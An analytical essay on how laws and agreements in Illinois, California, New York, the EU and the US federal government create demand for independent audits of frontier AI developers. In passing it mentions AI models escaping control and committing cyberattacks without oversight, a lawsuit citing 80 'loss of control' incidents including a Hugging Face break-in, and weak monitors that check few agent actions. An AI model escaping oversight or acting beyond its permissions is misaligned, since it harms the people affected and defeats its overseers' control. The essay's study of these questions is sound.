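Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois law, SB 315, on 6 July 2026. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) lists votes of 52 to 5 in the Senate and 110 to 0 in the House.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires audits of developers that have trained, or begun training, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and whose revenue, including that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year. These developers must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The Act defines these as risks of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. It counts only three causes: expert help with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks or serious crimes that a model commits without human oversight, and a model's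 escape from control.

The first audits are due in 2028. They must cover everything in the Act's section on frameworks, which also requires developers to publish reports on new models, send the state regular summaries of the risks from internal use, and avoid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. METR found that Anthropic's public risk report understated how fast the company's research was accelerating, and an Illinois auditor might examine a discrepancy like this. The auditor would have to judge whether the statement was materially misleading, and the Act excuses statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

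The rules on independence are much weaker than the Gujarat reform because the developer still chooses and pays its auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result, but the audit rules don't prevent a developer from replacing a strict auditor the following year. The Act also doesn't define "financial interest", so it is unclear whether the free use of models that METR depends on would count.

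Auditors must follow "generally accepted auditing standards", which don't yet exist in any detail for frontier AI. They can see all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published under the Act. The developer can require them to read confidential material on its premises and can limit the notes they take. The access rule mentions materials but not interviews or tests, so an auditor who wants to question staff or attack a model may have to negotiate for permission.

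Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It may redact text to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe the kind of information it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing that information. The state also gets a redacted copy, and the audit rules give it no clear right to the full one. However, the Act exempts any unredacted audit reports the state holds from freedom-of-information requests, so lawmakers apparently expected officials to obtain some.

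A bad audit does not automatically delay a release, and the audit rules don't require the developer to adopt the auditor's recommendations. The pressure comes from the state, which could use an auditor's signed statement that a developer departed from its duties as evidence against that developer. According to LegiScan, the Act provides for civil penalties but does not let private individuals sue under it.

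The duties to have a framework and to hire an auditor both begin on 1 January 2028, so an auditor who starts that month might find almost no record of compliance with the Illinois Act. The first audits could resemble the Type 1 reports that software companies buy, which describe controls on a single date. This problem should be smaller for developers that already publish a similar framework under California law.

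Illinois can also designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document as a substitute for its own rules, as long as the substitute requires independent audits at least substantially equivalent to the state's. A developer that then broke the federal rules would also violate the Illinois Act.

### Rules for auditors in California

California regulated auditors without requiring developers to hire them. The two laws, SB 813 and AB 1405, took their final form on 9 September 2026.

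CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) reproduces the text of a California law on AI auditors. By 1 January 2028, the state's Government Operations Agency must decide how an auditor can be designated an "independent verification organisation", a status for auditors with demonstrated expertise in assessing AI risks. The agency must also write procedures for suspending or ending a designation, for instance because of conflicts of interest, misrepresentation or poor cybersecurity. The law states that developers do not have to hire one of these organisations or undergo an audit to operate in California.

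The second law, whose text appears in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), creates a public register of auditors. From 2029, only registered auditors may sell or carry out audits of the controls that an AI developer or user needs to comply with state law. The state can remove auditors who break the rules, after giving them notice and a chance to correct the problem.

AB 1405 has stricter conflict-of-interest rules than Illinois does. Auditors may not assess a system or control that they helped design. People may not work on an audit if they had material responsibility for its subject at the developer in the past 12 months. The audit report must list anything within the scope that the auditor didn't examine and any important gaps in access. But the report goes to the developer, and the law doesn't require anyone to publish it.

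Lawmakers dropped a useful protection from AB 1405. An earlier version barred auditors from taking a job with a developer for 12 months after auditing it. The final law only forbids them to seek or accept one during the audit, so an auditor could finish a favourable report and start work at the developer days later. Licensed accountants can follow their profession's own independence rules instead.

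The Illinois and California laws would complement each other, but their dates don't match. Illinois will require audits a year before California's register opens, and California need not publish its criteria for expert auditors until the day the Illinois requirement takes effect. Other states may also help increase the supply of auditors. The Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* reports that Virginia has ordered a study of how to license AI auditors and could consider a bill in early 2027. The Coalition campaigns for such laws and suggested wording for the Illinois bill.

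### New York and the European Union

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) groups the amended Act with California's frontier law and parts of the EU's AI Act, all of which generally require developers to assess their risks and disclose how they manage them. New York can fine a developer up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, but the Act does not require an outside audit. It could still create some demand for audits, since a developer that has to publish statements about its safety may want someone to check them first.

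The EU comes closer to requiring outside testing. Its AI Act obliges companies to evaluate general-purpose models that pose systemic risk, a category that by default includes any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. The Act itself doesn't require outside evaluators. That commitment appears in the Code of Practice, a voluntary document from July 2025 that developers can use to show they comply with the Act. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused.

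Under the Code, signatories arrange for qualified independent evaluators to test a model in addition to their own tests. It allows two exceptions:

- The model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one that has already been through the Code's process.
- The developer searched early, for example with a public call open for 20 working days, and could not find a qualified evaluator.

A developer that relies on the second exception has to consider the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. This exception may matter a great deal in a field of a few hundred people. A developer could also abuse it by offering so little time or access that no good evaluator would accept, then reporting that it had found nobody. The Commission could guard against this by asking to see the terms the developer offered.

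Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for these models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and order a developer to restrict or withdraw a model. It can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $20 billion in sales, 3% is $600 million, or 200 times New York's maximum for a repeat violation. A developer that broke a promise in the Code would have to show that it met the Act's requirements in some other way, though breaking the promise is not an offence in itself.

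### The federal bill and the White House accord

Congress could replace this patchwork with a single national requirement. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House proposal, would require frontier developers to admit embedded outside evaluators. Rubio-Licht reported on 15 September that OpenAI was backing the proposal.

The White House chose a voluntary agreement instead. On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, summarises it as a commitment to internal controls, audits and board oversight. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes much of the text, which sets out four layers:

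1. The company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and after release. It also ensures that they don't hack other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended".
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives the reports and ensures that someone fixes the problems they identify.

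The wording of the third layer matters because the company decides how its controls are intended to work. If a developer designs a monitor to check 5% of its agents' actions, and the monitor does check 5%, an auditor could truthfully report that the control is operating as intended, even if 5% were far too little.

Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord neither appoints a common auditor nor specifies a single testing method. Desai, whose firm Schellman sells such assessments, criticises the accord for not defining the auditor's qualifications or independence. She gives the example of a firm that helps design a developer's controls, agrees to a narrow audit of them and issues a favourable report. From 2029, California's law would forbid this in the audits it covers, while the accord only requires the auditor to be "independent".

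The accord also doesn't require anyone to publish an audit, and only a committee of the developer's own board is guaranteed to see a failed safety check. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology had told Rubio-Licht two weeks earlier that outside evaluation needs a way to alert relevant outsiders to such failures.

The accord may still have encouraged OpenAI's embedded assessments, although Altman had promised outside evaluators before he signed it. The accord also says it may make sense to turn its steps into law later, which could encourage companies to develop workable audits before lawmakers design audits for them.

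The table compares what each law, code or agreement would require of a developer.

| Source of demand | Who must be audited | Against what | By whom | From when | Publication | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developers | The Act's duties, including following their own framework | A competent firm that the developer chooses and pays | 2028, every year | Summary and redacted report within 30 days | Civil penalties |
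| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Nobody | Recognised standards, if a developer buys a covered audit | Registered auditors, some with a state designation | Criteria by 2028, register from 2029 | None required for audit reports | Auditors can lose their registration |
| New York RAISE Act | Nobody | No audit criteria | No auditor required | 2027 | The developer's own disclosures | Up to $1 million, then $3 million, for breaking other duties |
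| EU Code of Practice | Signatories with high-risk general-purpose models, with two exceptions | The Code's tests for systemic risk | Qualified independent evaluators | Signatures from 2025, fines from August 2026 | Mainly to the Commission | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million for breaching the AI Act |
| FRONTIER Act (proposal) | Frontier developers | Model safety | Embedded outside evaluators | Only if Congress passes it | Depends on the final text | Depends on the final text |
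| White House accord | The six signatories | Whether controls work as the company intends | Any independent auditor or evaluator | Signed September 2026 | None required | None |

Anthropic has asked for a stricter requirement than any of these. *SB 813* (2026), a July analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, describes how the company's position changed. In 2024 Anthropic expected the law to require outside testing eventually, but wanted to experiment first. In June 2026 Amodei called for mandatory testing by qualified third parties in four areas: cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three.

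Anthropic's accompanying proposal would also have evaluators publish a review of each developer's latest risk report. The review would judge how rigorous the report's analysis was, whether its redactions were appropriate and whether the evaluators agreed with its estimate of the risk. Illinois doesn't require auditors to do any of this. Anthropic has a commercial interest here, because it already has METR inside the company and a legal duty would put a similar burden on its rivals. But that shared burden is also a good argument for making audits compulsory, since a careful developer shouldn't have to choose between being audited and keeping up with its rivals.

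### Legal protection in return for an audit

Where audits are voluntary, lawmakers can reward developers for buying them. One possible reward is protection from lawsuits, and California's SB 813 changed a great deal on this point before it became law. Suppose a criminal uses an AI model to shut down a hospital's computers, and an injured patient sues the developer. If a state-approved body had certified the model, the result would have depended on the version of the bill:

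- **Affirmative defence.** In an early version, the developer could defeat the claim by proving that the model held a certificate at the time of the injury.
- **Rebuttable presumption.** In a later version, the court would have assumed that the developer had taken reasonable care, and the patient would have had to prove otherwise.
- **Evidence only.** Under the law as signed, an audit that follows a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case.

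The signed law therefore mostly confirms that a court may consider the audit along with other evidence, and it gives developers no legal protection for being audited. It also can't help anyone yet, because the agency has until 2028 to publish its requirements and criteria.

The argument for stronger legal protection is that, without it, a voluntary audit can make a developer worse off. The audit costs money and may produce a written list of weaknesses that an injured person's lawyer can later use. Protection would give even a developer with few customers a reason to agree to an audit. Fathom, the non-profit that promotes government-licensed evaluators, sponsored SB 813, while technology trade associations opposed it.

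The argument against protection is that the patient could lose the case because of an auditor's mistake. A developer that cut corners and hired a lax auditor could receive a certificate it didn't deserve, and would then be better protected than a more careful developer without one.

A rough calculation shows why protection increases demand for both good and bad audits. Imagine that a developer expects lawsuits to cost it $10 million a year on average, and that a certificate would halve this cost. An audit costs $1 million, a strict auditor would certify the developer half the time, and a lenient one would do so 95% of the time. The developer's expected gain is

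- 0.50 × $5 million − $1 million = $1.5 million with the strict auditor
- 0.95 × $5 million − $1 million = $3.75 million with the lenient one

The protection makes even a strict audit worth buying, but the developer gains another $2.25 million by choosing the lenient auditor. If an audit reduced the expected cost of lawsuits by only 5%, as might happen under a rule like California's, the developer would lose $750,000 on the strict audit (0.50 × $0.5 million − $1 million) unless it brought other benefits worth at least that much.

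California's choice is sensible while nobody inspects AI auditors. A rebuttable presumption would be easier to defend if a public body later chose the auditors or regularly rechecked their work. The presumption should cover only the harms and model versions that the auditor examined, and a developer that withheld evidence from the auditor should lose it.

### Insurance

An insurer could reward a good audit by charging less. The basic price of liability insurance is the chance of a claim multiplied by its likely size, plus a margin for costs and profit. If an insurer believes that a developer has a 2% chance each year of causing a $500 million loss, the expected loss is $10 million, and with a 30% margin the premium is $13 million. If the developer then fixes a weakness found by an audit, and the insurer lowers its estimate to 1.5% as a result, the premium would fall to $9.75 million. The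 developer would save $3.25 million, more than the price of a $1 million audit.

Insurers would have their own money at stake, so they could also insist on choosing the auditor, which would stop developers from picking a lenient one. Insurers already use similar leverage in cybersecurity, where many ask about a company's login protections before covering it.

The 2% and the 1.5% are hard to estimate for frontier AI. Insurers set car premiums using millions of past accidents, but there are only a handful of frontier developers, and their models change every few months. One flaw could also harm thousands of customers at once, so an insurer covering many of them might face all their claims together. Insurers usually respond to such uncertainty by capping payouts or excluding the risk. A policy capped at $500 million gives the insurer little reason to care whether an audit examined a risk of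 $50 billion in damage.

No frontier developer appears to have disclosed that an outside safety audit lowered its insurance premium. The closest arrangement is offered by AIUC, the company behind the AIUC-1 standard, which combines certification with insurance for businesses that sell AI agents. That could produce useful data on whether certified agents cause fewer claims, but mostly for everyday failures, such as a customer-service agent promising an unauthorised refund.

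### Public procurement

A government can also require an audit before it buys a developer's products. Similarly, under a programme called FedRAMP, American federal agencies normally use a cloud service only after a recognised independent firm has assessed its security. The provider can reuse the resulting authorisation with other agencies, so one assessment can give it access to a large market.

Government contracts could give AI developers a strong incentive to be audited. A $200 million contract with a 20% profit margin would earn a developer $40 million, and a $1 million audit would cost only 2.5% of that. A contract can also be more specific than a law. It could require a new audit whenever the developer changes the model, give the agency the unredacted report, and let the agency cancel if the developer ignores a serious finding.

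This would work less well if the agency had no alternative supplier. Only a few companies make frontier models, and a ministry that has built its services around one of them can't easily switch because of a bad audit report. Purchasing staff may also check only that a certificate exists. To avoid this, they could ask bidders for the audit's scope, limits and unresolved findings.

Neither the White House accord nor California's two laws require developers to be audited before selling to the government. Companies may ask for audits in private contracts, but there is no public example of a frontier developer winning or losing a government contract because of one. A government could change this without a new AI law by adding an audit clause the next time it buys access to a model.

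### Lawsuits

An audit can help or hurt a developer in court. In many American negligence cases, the central question is whether the defendant took reasonable care. One well-known test, from Judge Learned Hand in 1947, treats a failure to take a precaution as negligent if

*B* < *P* × *L*

where *B* is the cost of the precaution, *P* is the probability of harm without it and *L* is the size of the harm. Suppose an auditor reports a weakness with a 0.5% chance of causing $1 billion in damage, and the developer could fix it for $2 million. The expected harm is $5 million, so ignoring the report would look negligent. If the developer fixes the weakness promptly, the same report becomes evidence that it took care.

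A developer might prefer not to know what an audit would find. Its lawyers could advise against a voluntary audit, or keep one confidential by having it done as part of their legal advice. Compulsory audits remove most of this choice, and Illinois will require them from 2028. Injured people can't sue under the Illinois Act, but they may be able to use the published reports as evidence in ordinary lawsuits.

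California's suit against OpenAI, filed in November 2026, may be an early test of how courts treat outside investigations. According to ITPro, Attorney General Rob Bonta called the Hugging Face break-in one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", and accused OpenAI of putting growth and speed ahead of safety. OpenAI announced its four embedded assessments the same week. ITPro sees political pressure behind that announcement, but the plan for outside evaluators was already two months old.

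The report by METR and Redwood Research could help both sides. OpenAI could argue that a company indifferent to safety would not have let outsiders read its agents' transcripts and publish what they found. California could point to OpenAI's limits on the investigation's scope. The report provides little evidence about most of the 80 incidents, because the investigation covered only one.

The embedded assessments began after the events in the lawsuit, so they can't show that OpenAI was careful at the time, but they might affect what happens next. In a settlement, the state could require OpenAI to accept regular audits for several years by an auditor that the state approves and that reports directly to it. American authorities have often imposed outside monitors on companies through settlements. The case is only weeks old, and no court has ruled on whether an outside audit makes a frontier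 developer more or less liable.
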